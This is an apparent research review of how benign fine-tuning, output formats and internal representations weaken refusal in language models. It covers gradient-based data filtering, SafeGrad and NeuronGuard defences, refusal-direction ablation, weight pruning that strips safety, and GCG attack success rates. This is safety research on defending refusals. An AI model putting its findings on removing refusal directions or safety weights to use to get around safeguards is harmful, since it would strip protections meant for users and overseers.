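The researchers also tested whether a model could learn a useful task with less damage to its safety. They trained it on 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Randomly chosen problems raised accuracy from 18.4% to 21.0% and attack success rate (ASR) from 0% to 41.0%. The problems with the lowest gradient scores raised accuracy to 19.2% and ASR to 19.4%. The paper treats the two accuracies as similar, but the low-scoring problems produced less than a third of the improvement. Accuracy varied between runs by about as much as these gains, so the experiment can't show whether keeping the model safer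 limited its improvement in mathematics.

The rewriting experiment used lists, and the style training by Xiao and colleagues covered lists, code and several kinds of writing. Neither study trained a model on JSON answers or tool calls, which could weaken refusals more or less than the formats tested.

### Filtering a full training set

Lists and mathematics may not be the main problem in a larger, more varied collection. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) searched Tulu 3, a public set of 939,343 training examples. They compared each example's gradient with those of 43,469 unsafe answers, using the whole answer, not just its first tokens. They then removed the 20% of examples with the most similar gradients and trained four models on the rest.

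The table compares these models with models trained after the same amount of data was removed at random. ASR is the success rate of GCG, an automated attack that adds a string of tokens to a harmful request. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, many of which are about the form of the answer.

| Model | ASR, random removal | ASR, gradient filter | IFEval, random removal | IFEval, gradient filter |
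|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 52.0% | 37.0% | 45.2% | 46.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 40.0% | 30.3% | 44.2% | 43.4% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.0% | 41.3% | 39.5% | 38.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.7% | 7.0% | 65.7% | 66.1% |

All four models became harder to attack, and their ability to follow instructions barely changed. The improvement was smaller against a second attack, which spreads a harmful aim over several turns of conversation. When Reddy and colleagues filtered the same data with the scoring method from *What is in Your Safe Data?*, the results were mostly close to those from removing data at random.

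The filter removed 7.9%, 17.2% and 19.4% of the three main mathematics sets, but it should have removed more than 20% if mathematics were especially damaging. It also removed 18.7% of a set of table tasks. In one set of coding examples, it removed answers containing runnable code slightly less often than the rest. These figures are evidence against a general link between structured answers and unsafe behaviour.

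Among narrower kinds of example, the filter disproportionately selected mathematics solutions in which a program had crashed, simple requests for a Python function, and arithmetic word problems. Reddy and colleagues suggest that short, direct tasks may reinforce a habit of complying immediately, but they call these patterns "suggestive rather than established". They removed all the examples together, so they can't tell which kinds made the difference.

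A high similarity score also doesn't prove that an example weakens refusal. The filter removed about 40% of the examples in two sets intended for safety training, including some plain refusals. It may have removed them partly because the requests were about harmful topics.

A separate test shows that gradients can reflect more than format. Reddy and colleagues studied two models that had become broadly harmful after training on insecure code. They compared the gradients for the insecure code, and for similar-looking secure code, with the gradients for the models' harmful answers. A random insecure example matched the harmful answers more closely than a random secure one 86.5% of the time in a Mistral model and 60.4% in a Qwen model, compared with 50% by chance. Both sets were code, so format can't explain the difference.

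### Does the damage require gradient conflict?

If benign fine-tuning weakens refusal because its gradients oppose those of safety training, examples without this conflict should be safe to train on. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Safety Routing Breaks* with three versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The released model had an attack success rate (ASR) of 6.2%, and extra safety training had reduced this to 0% in the other two versions. They then fine-tuned each version on 100 Alpaca examples, chosen either at random or because one of two published methods ranked them as least in conflict with safety.

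| Version of the model | ASR, random examples | ASR, low conflict (first method) | ASR, low conflict (second method) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| 256 extra safety examples | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| About 10,000 extra safety examples | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

The low-conflict examples did less damage than random ones in five of the six comparisons, but the attack success rate still exceeded 52% every time. Guo and colleagues conclude that conflict affects how severe the loss is but is not necessary for it to occur.

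Some of the low-conflict examples identified by the first method may still have conflicted with refusal, however. As Guo and colleagues describe it, the method ranked examples only by their similarity to harmful ones. *What is in Your Safe Data?* had found that kind of ranking unreliable, because training on the lowest-ranked examples raised ASR to 53.1%, compared with 46.6% for the highest-ranked. The lowest-ranked examples were much safer only when the researchers also compared each example with safe answers.

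Yi and colleagues measured the conflict directly, using the cosine between the task gradient and the safety gradient. They found no conflict when all the task data were harmless (cosine 0.02). The cosine fell to −0.05 when a quarter of the data were harmful and to −0.16 when all of them were.

Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronGuard*, report the opposite for harmless data. When they trained a Llama model to label film reviews as positive or negative, the task and safety gradients conflicted in a large fraction of the training steps. The average can be near zero, as Yi and colleagues found, even when many steps conflict. The safety objectives also differed. Yi and colleagues' objective was for the model to keep its original predictions on harmful requests, while Gao and colleagues' was for it to refuse even with some of its neurons switched off, which requires larger changes. Whether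 a task conflicts with safety therefore depends partly on how researchers define the safety objective.

### The effect of the training method

The training method mattered much more than the choice of examples. Guo and colleagues compared full fine-tuning, which can change every parameter, with LoRA, which learns a small correction to the model's weights. The table shows ASR and the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, after training on Alpaca examples. Before training, the Llama model had an ASR of 6.2% and an MMLU score of 68.6%, and the Qwen model had an ASR of 7.3% and an MMLU score of 74.3%.

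| Model and method | ASR, 100 examples | ASR, 5,000 examples | MMLU, 100 examples | MMLU, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, full | 75.4% | 71.2% | 55.0% | 28.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 2.4% | 44.8% | 68.2% | 65.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, full | 63.6% | 57.9% | 69.7% | 50.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | 4.5% | 9.1% | 74.2% | 71.7% |

Full fine-tuning badly damaged general knowledge as well as refusal. After 5,000 examples, the Llama model scored only 28.0% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25% because each question has four options. We can therefore learn little from this result about whether formatting and refusal compete for capacity.

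LoRA training on 100 examples made neither model less safe. With 5,000 examples, the Llama model's ASR rose to 44.8% while its MMLU score fell by only 3.3 points, so it refused less often without losing much knowledge. The same training raised the Qwen model's ASR by less than 2 points. The two models are similar in size, so parameter count doesn't explain the difference.

Refusals were also easy to restore. After training on 100 Alpaca examples, 10 safety examples were enough to bring ASR back to 0%, and after 5,000 examples, 50 were enough. For the Llama models with extra safety training, general test scores mostly stayed level or rose during this repair, except for a 10.6-point drop on a reading test after full fine-tuning. The generally small losses suggest that the network had room for both refusal and its new training. However, these tests did not measure whether the repaired models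 refused too many harmless requests.

Guo and colleagues argue that benign fine-tuning leaves the model able to recognise harm but disrupts the last steps that turn recognition into a refusal. Their evidence includes the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive a model's predictions are to small changes in its parameters. On average, a single direction in each part of the network accounted for 49% of this sensitivity for refusals, compared with 27% for science questions. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, sensitivity in part of the final layer rose 11.2 times for refusals and 1.2 times for science questions.

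They also found that after benign fine-tuning, the signal for refusing still rose through the layers, but the signal for complying rose higher. Copying the final layer's activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. That figure is less impressive than it looks because almost no computation follows the final layer, so copying its activations nearly copies the answer.

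A simpler test supports their argument better. When they started the model's answer with an apology, the attack success rate fell from 85.7% to 34.9% in one version of the Llama model and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another. The apology taught the model nothing about harm, so the model still had much of what it needed to refuse.

### Learning to answer instead of refusing

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, propose that training on harmless data weakens safety when it teaches a model to answer requests it would otherwise have refused. They tested this by training a model on harmless requests it tended to refuse, paired with ordinary helpful answers. In one experiment, they used four sets of 100 examples with the same answers in each set, but the model had refused the requests in some sets more often than in others before training. The harm score is the average rating of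 the trained model's answers to harmful requests, from 1 for a clear refusal to 5 for explicit help.

| Training requests refused beforehand | Harm score after training |
|---|---|
| 6% | 1.07 |
| 18% | 1.62 |
| 49% | 1.72 |
| 88% | 2.03 |

The answers were the same in all four sets, so neither their format nor the work of producing them can explain the increase. The result fits the competing-objectives explanation, because the training repeatedly rewards the model for putting an answer ahead of a refusal. Wang and colleagues trained only once on each set, so the small difference between the two middle scores may be due to chance.

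They also found that the habit spread to harmful requests only when the model could not learn a rule that covered just the training examples. A fixed format might provide such a rule and confine the damage to requests in that format. This would fit Xiao and colleagues' finding that training on a style weakens refusals most in that same style.

The examples that *What is in Your Safe Data?* identified as most damaging did little harm to three newer models. Their harm scores were 1.04 to 1.59, compared with 1.00 to 1.13 for ordinary Alpaca data. One of the models had refused only 2% of those requests before training, so it had few refusals to unlearn. The training method may also have contributed, since Wang and colleagues used LoRA in several of their experiments. The large effect of lists on Llama-2 may therefore not apply to current models.

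This account also suggests that a company could check formatted data before training by giving the model the harmless requests in that data and counting the refusals. If the model refuses many of them, training on answers to those requests could weaken safety even if the format is simple.

### Keeping safety and task performance together

Gradient surgery, which removes the part of one gradient that opposes another, gives a more direct test of whether a network can keep both skills. SafeGrad, from Yi and colleagues, also uses 100 safety examples and penalises the model for departing from its original predictions on them. NeuronGuard, from Gao and colleagues, randomly picks which of the two conflicting gradients to alter. It also trains the model to refuse while the neurons most associated with harmful requests are inactive, so that refusal does not depend on a few neurons.

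The table compares each method with ordinary fine-tuning on the same task. For SafeGrad, ASR is the share of unsafe answers to plain harmful requests, averaged over training sets in which 5 to 25% of the examples were harmful. For NeuronGuard, the task data were harmless, and ASR is the success rate of GCG attacks.

| Method, model and task | ASR, ordinary | ASR, protected | Task accuracy, ordinary | Task accuracy, protected |
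|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGrad, Gemma-3-4B, film reviews | 49.4% | 4.0% | 94.3% | 93.7% |
| SafeGrad, Gemma-3-4B, news topics | 42.0% | 3.9% | 86.7% | 85.9% |
| SafeGrad, Gemma-3-4B, mathematics | 33.2% | 3.8% | 60.0% | 66.2% |
| SafeGrad, Llama-3-8B, film reviews | 53.1% | 2.9% | 94.7% | 94.5% |
| NeuronGuard, Llama-3.1-8B, film reviews | 35% | 1% | 93% | 92% |
| NeuronGuard, Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 32% | 1% | 65% | 62% |
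| NeuronGuard, Qwen2.5-7B, film reviews | 40% | 1% | 92% | 89% |
| NeuronGuard, Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 40% | 1% | 65% | 58% |

With SafeGrad, the same network kept nearly all of its task accuracy and most of its refusals, so limited capacity is a poor explanation for the refusals it lost in ordinary training. However, the film-review and news tasks require only a label, a much simpler format than an elaborate JSON schema.

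Gradient surgery accounts for only part of SafeGrad's gains. When 20% of the training data were harmful, mixing in safety examples gave an attack success rate of 32.7%. Surgery with ordinary safety examples gave 11.7%, and adding the penalty for changed predictions lowered it to 4.4%. SafeGrad also includes a batch of safety examples in every training step, while simple mixing spreads 100 of them among 1,000 others. Some of the improvement may therefore come from giving safety more weight, as Xin and colleagues found for gradient surgery in translation. If harmless data cause no conflict, surgery has nothing to remove and any protection must come from the safety examples.

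When Gao and colleagues removed the gradient correction from NeuronGuard, accuracy on film reviews fell from 92% to 59%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and the model became easier to attack. The network and data were the same, so the low accuracy came from how the training combined the two objectives. Correcting both gradients at once, as the original form of gradient surgery does, gave only 66%. The large gap between two similar corrections suggests that the result is sensitive to training details.

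NeuronGuard still reduced task performance, most clearly in mathematics, where the Qwen model lost 7 points. Performance also fell as Gao and colleagues made the safety training more demanding. The Llama model labelled 92% of film reviews correctly when 5% of neurons were inactive during that training, but 84% when 25% were inactive. Refusal and the task may compete for neurons when training forces refusal to spread across more of the network. But accuracy also fell to 89% when the researchers kept 5% of neurons inactive and doubled the weight on safety, so the balance between the objectives could account for at least part of the loss.

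## Do formatting and refusal use the same internal features and weights?

Formatting and refusal must share some of a model's weights, because both depend on understanding the request. How much more they share is unknown, since nobody appears to have compared the two within the same model. Researchers have separately studied which parts of a model produce safety behaviour and how models represent format instructions, and neither set of studies has found a shortage of capacity.

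### Storing more features than dimensions

Many researchers treat a model's activations as a sum of features. Each feature is a property of the text, such as "this request is harmful" or "the user wants JSON", and has its own direction. A layer with 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to each other. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that small networks can store more features than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap, which they call superposition.

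In one experiment, a network was trained to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important and dropped the others. When each feature was inactive on 80% of inputs, the network stored four. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

Overlapping directions cause interference, because reading one feature also picks up part of any active feature that overlaps with it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of three features in a plane, with directions 120° apart, so the dot product of any two is −½. The network reads a feature by taking the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction and setting negative results to zero. The table shows the readings when each active feature has a strength of 1, using the invented labels harm,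 JSON and French for the three features.

| Active features | Harm reading | JSON reading | French reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Harm and JSON | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| Harm, JSON and French | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If this network refused only when the harm reading was above 0.7, it would refuse a harmful request in prose and comply with the same request in JSON. The shared-capacity explanation requires something like this to happen in a real model. In the last row, the three directions cancel out, so no method could recover the features from the activations. The problem in the second row is less serious because, if no more than two features were ever active together, every combination would still produce different activations, and a later layer with a better method could recover both features in full.

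Training may leave interference in place between features that rarely occur together. Shi and colleagues also store two features in a single dimension by pointing them in opposite directions. If each is independently active with probability p, the readings are wrong only when both are active, which has probability p². If p is 1%, that is one input in 10,000. Harmful requests for JSON are presumably rare in training too, so training may have put little pressure on the model to separate its formatting and refusal features. Adding such examples should then push the directions apart, which would fit the quick repairs that Chen and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues achieved with a few hundred examples or fewer. In that case, the interference came from how the network had arranged its features, and the network had enough capacity to arrange them better.

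The overlap in the example is large because a plane is so small. For d features in m dimensions, with every direction scaled to length one, the largest overlap between any two directions must satisfy:

largest overlap ≥ √[(d − m) / (m(d − 1))]

This limit, called the Welch bound, is 0.5 for three features in two dimensions. For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, the width of Llama-3.1-8B, it is about 0.016. The features for harm and JSON therefore need not overlap much in a model of that size, although training could still produce a larger overlap. Small overlaps can also add up when many features are active. Shi and colleagues report that computing new features takes more width than storing them. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far their toy results apply to real networks.

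### Overlap without competition

Two behaviours overlap when both use the same component, and they compete when more use by one leaves less for the other. A model needs to understand a request both to format an answer and to refuse the request, but reading a feature doesn't use it up, so this kind of overlap doesn't cause competition.

A request for JSON lowers activation along the harm direction if the angle between the harm and JSON directions is more than 90°, and raises it if the angle is less than 90°. If the activation rises, the model might refuse harmless requests for JSON.

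Shi and colleagues describe a measure of how much of a dimension each feature has to itself:

Cᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

Here wᵢ is the direction of feature i, and the sum covers all features, including i. A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1, while each of the three features in the plane has 1 / (1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔. The total cannot exceed the number of dimensions, which is 2 here. Once a layer reaches that limit, one feature can gain capacity only if others lose some. But training fixes these capacities, so they don't change when a user asks for JSON. A feature's low capacity also does not by itself make a model worse at a task.

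### Locating safety in the weights

The best-known search for safety-specific weights comes from Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (a different team from the one behind *Jailbroken*). They studied Llama-2-7B-Chat and its 13-billion-parameter version. For each weight w, they estimated how much the loss L would change if the weight were set to zero:

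importance(w) = average of |w × ∂L/∂w|

They scored each weight once for refusals of harmful requests and once for answers to ordinary instructions, then removed the weights that scored high only for refusals. Removing less than 3% of the smaller model's weights raised its attack success rate (ASR) to nearly 100%, while its average accuracy on six general tests fell from 58% but stayed above 50%. Removing fewer than 100 of 4,096 directions from the weight matrices had a similar effect. The ASR included any answer without a stock refusal phrase, even a garbled one, but the accuracy scores suggest that the model still worked.

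Some of the weights with the highest scores for refusal were also needed for ordinary answers. When Wei, Huang and colleagues removed the high-scoring weights without sparing these, accuracy fell to about 35%. This overlap is not evidence that refusal and general ability compete, since removing the weights damaged both.

Another experiment by Wei, Huang and colleagues bears on whether benign fine-tuning weakens refusal by overwriting the weights that refusal needs. If it does, freezing those weights should prevent the damage. They froze the 48% of weights that mattered most for safety and trained the model on ordinary Alpaca instructions. With 10 examples, freezing lowered the ASR after training from 53% to 34%. With 50 examples, the ASR was 91% with or without freezing. Training had apparently bypassed the refusal mechanism without changing the weights behind it, so a loss of refusals does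 not show that the new task took over refusal's weights.

Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, did the reverse experiment. They copied weights from a safety-trained model into a matching model without that training, to find out which weights transferred refusal. They used a pair of 7-billion-parameter Qwen models and a pair of 8-billion-parameter Llama models. Each layer of these models has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP part, which processes each token separately.

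The table shows their largest test, on the Qwen pair. They used only requests that the safety-trained model refused and the other model answered, so each figure is the share of this difference that the copied weights transferred.

| Weights copied | Harmful requests refused, of 100 | Harmless requests refused, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| All attention parts | 8 | 2 |
| All MLP parts | 61 | 33 |
| First half of the layers | 24 | 4 |
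| Second half of the layers | 44 | 7 |
| MLP parts of layers 8 to 11 | 13 | 1 |

The MLP parts transferred far more refusals than the attention parts in both pairs, but they contain several times as many weights, which may account for some of the gap. Layers 8 to 11 transferred more than any other block of four, but only 13 of the 100 refusals. In the Llama pair, no single block restored more than two refusals out of 30.

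The blocks also depended on each other. Copying six of the seven MLP blocks in the Qwen pair produced 64 refusals, while copying all seven produced 61. Refusal in these models is concentrated in some places but isn't confined to one separable part.

### The case against a separate safety region

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, argue that no set of directions in a model's weights is specific to safety. They studied five Llama and Qwen models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters. For each, they subtracted the base model's weights from the aligned model's and found the main directions of the difference. Training on harmful answers changed the weights along these directions to the same extent as training on mathematics did. If the directions were specific to safety, training on harmful answers should have changed the weights along them more.

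When Ponkshe and colleagues restricted an update to these directions, training on mathematics improved the model's mathematics more than it did along random directions, and training on harmful data made the model more harmful. They conclude that any training is effective along these directions.

They also trained Qwen2.5 3B on data that were one-fifth harmful and four-fifths mathematics, and tried to filter out the harm. Without the filter, training raised the model's mathematics score from 61% to 73% and its harmfulness from 1.47 to 1.99 on a five-point scale. When the filter blocked half of the directions, the scores were 65% and 1.69, so it reduced the useful learning along with the harm.

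These results are compatible with those of Wei, Huang and colleagues, who excluded everything that ordinary answers needed and found a small remainder specific to refusal. Ponkshe and colleagues examined the largest changes from safety training without this exclusion, and found that most were general-purpose. Safety training probably makes both general-purpose and refusal-specific changes.

Ponkshe and colleagues also found overlap in the activations. The activations for two sets of harmful prompts were not always closer to each other than to those for mathematics prompts. However, they recorded these activations at the end of the answer, and researchers usually extract the refusal direction from activations before the answer begins.

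None of the three studies measured formatting separately. They used mathematics, ordinary instructions or general tests to represent useful behaviour, so refusal could share more or fewer weights with writing JSON than their figures suggest.

### Several refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found a refusal direction by gradient descent instead of averaging activations as Arditi and colleagues did. They trained it so that adding it made the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it made the model answer harmful ones with little change to its answers to harmless ones. In Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, they found sets of up to five perpendicular directions. Any positive mixture of the directions in a set controlled refusal.

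Larger Qwen2.5 models supported more of these refusal directions. Wollschläger and colleagues suggest that this is because their activations are wider, with 5,120 dimensions in the 14-billion-parameter model and 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Few other studies of model internals link refusal to network size, but this one did not test whether the extra directions help a model refuse when it must also follow a format.

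Directions at right angles can still affect each other. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one refusal direction, a second at right angles to it weakened in later layers, because the layers in between do more than add directions together. They therefore proposed a stricter test. Two directions λ and μ are independent if, at every layer:

cos(x, λ) is the same with and without μ, and cos(x, μ) is the same with and without λ

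where x is the model's activations. They found several refusal directions that came close to meeting this condition. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them together raised the ASR each time, and removing four or more worked better than removing the single averaged direction. A format demand could thus weaken one refusal mechanism and leave others intact, and a study that tracks only one direction could misjudge the loss.

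Inside a model, declining for lack of knowledge, which Usman measured, also seems to differ from refusing to do harm. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) compared directions in Qwen3-4B for three reasons to decline: an ambiguous question, missing knowledge and a safety concern. Subtracting the ambiguity direction made the model decline less often when it lacked knowledge, but barely affected safety refusals. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that, at every layer of six models, the activations for knowledge and safety refusals were less alike than those for matched control prompts.

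### Recognising harm and still complying

Refusing a harmful request takes at least two steps, recognising the harm and acting on it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that models represent these separately. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that end the user's turn. Harmful instructions that the model obeyed clustered with other harmful instructions at the first position, but with accepted instructions at the second.

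To test whether the two signals have different effects, Zhao and colleagues followed harmless instructions with a question about whether the prompt could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". Pushing its activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No", although both directions can make a model refuse harmless requests.

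A reader of the researchers' post on this work, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, objected that "No" is an answer to the question, not a refusal. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may be fairly shallow and mainly produce refusal words that suit the context. If so, the direction would have little effect in a form whose fields leave no room for such words, even if the model had recognised the harm.

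Zhao and colleagues also used the harmfulness signal in Qwen2 to detect jailbreaks. Their detector correctly classified 75% of harmful prompts that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier. Training the model to accept harmful instructions barely changed the signal. *HARC* (2026) also found separate directions in five model families, and in Llama-3.1-8B they diverged most in the late layers.

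A model could therefore recognise a harmful request for JSON and still fulfil it. The closest evidence comes from tool use. A weaker refusal signal predicts unsafe tool calls, but Gupta and colleagues found that it only partly causes them. Rodríguez and colleagues found that the activations shift as soon as tools are visible, before the prompt includes a request for a call. This again suggests that the shift comes more from the setting than from producing the call.

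### How models represent a format instruction

Models also represent format instructions partly as directions. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, studied Phi-3 Mini, Mistral 7B and two Gemma 2 models. They ran each request with and without an instruction such as "answer in JSON" and averaged the difference at the last token of the prompt:

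v = average of (activations with the instruction − activations without it)

They then left the instruction out of new prompts and added v to the activations at one layer, scaled to match its average level in prompts that contained the instruction. The share of answers in the right format rose from about 10% to about 30%. With written instructions, the share was 60 to 90%, so the vector captures only part of what a model does with an instruction. In Phi-3, the tokens that the JSON vector promoted most included opening braces and the word "JSON".

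Other work suggests that an instruction involves more than one feature. *SAIF* (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, of which only a few are active at once, to find features that consistently switch on when a prompt contains a given instruction, such as a request to translate. It then steered the model with a set of these features. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) found a single vector for tool calling that works across tools and subjects. The text that sets up the tools makes the model inclined to call one by default, but the meaning of the request can suppress that inclination. If so, whether a model with tools holds back would depend on its priorities, because it would need a strong enough reason not to act.

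Stolfo and colleagues' method is nearly the same as the one Arditi and colleagues used for refusal, and both use activations from near the end of the prompt. The format and refusal directions can conflict there without interfering with each other's signal. Suppose the JSON direction adds 3 to the score of an opening brace, and the refusal direction adds 2 to the score of "Sorry" (these numbers are invented). If the two scores were equal before and no other token is likely, the model opens with the brace with probability e³ / (e³ + e²), or 73%. Both features are at full strength and perfectly readable, so they compete for the output. Training could resolve this conflict by making the refusal direction add more to the score of "Sorry".

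### A direct test of overlap

A direct test would start by finding the format, harm and refusal directions in the same model. Researchers could compute the format direction using only harmless requests, and the other two using only requests for prose answers, so that neither calculation mixes formatting with harm or refusal. The format instruction should come before the request, so that the request always ends at the same point in the prompt.

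The next step is to measure the angle between the directions. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.016. That baseline is too lenient, because real activations share some dominant directions regardless of the prompt. A fairer comparison would use the direction for an unrelated instruction, such as a length limit. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) extracts refusal directions at three depths, from about a third to three quarters of the way through the network, and a format study would also need to extract directions at several depths.

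The angle between the formatting and refusal directions cannot by itself distinguish overlap from competition. Researchers would also have to remove each direction in turn, as Wollschläger and colleagues did for pairs of refusal directions, because overlap and competition predict different results.

| Relation between the two | Remove the format direction | Remove the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|
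| Separate | Harm and refusal signals stay the same | Formatting stays the same |
| Overlap without competition | Harm or refusal signal weakens | Formatting gets worse |
| Competition for capacity | Harm or refusal signal recovers | Difficult formatting improves |
| Competition for the output | Signals stay the same, but the model refuses more | Formatting improves only on harmful requests |

Removing the format direction might make a model return to prose and refuse there, whether or not formatting and refusal share internal features, so counting refusals would not be enough to tell. Researchers could avoid this problem by enforcing a JSON schema with a free-text field in every condition and comparing the internal signals as well as the answers.

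Researchers could also add the format direction to the model's activations while it processes harmful requests that never mention JSON. If the harm signal then falls, the interference comes from the internal representation of the format rather than the wording of the instruction.

Finally, researchers would make the schema steadily more complex while keeping the request and the prompt length the same. They would track the harm signal at the end of the request and the refusal signal just before the answer. If capacity is short, one or both signals should weaken, and weaken faster in narrower networks with similar training. If a signal weakens, restoring it to the level it has when the model answers in prose should bring the refusals back. If they don't return, the weaker signal was not why the model stopped refusing.
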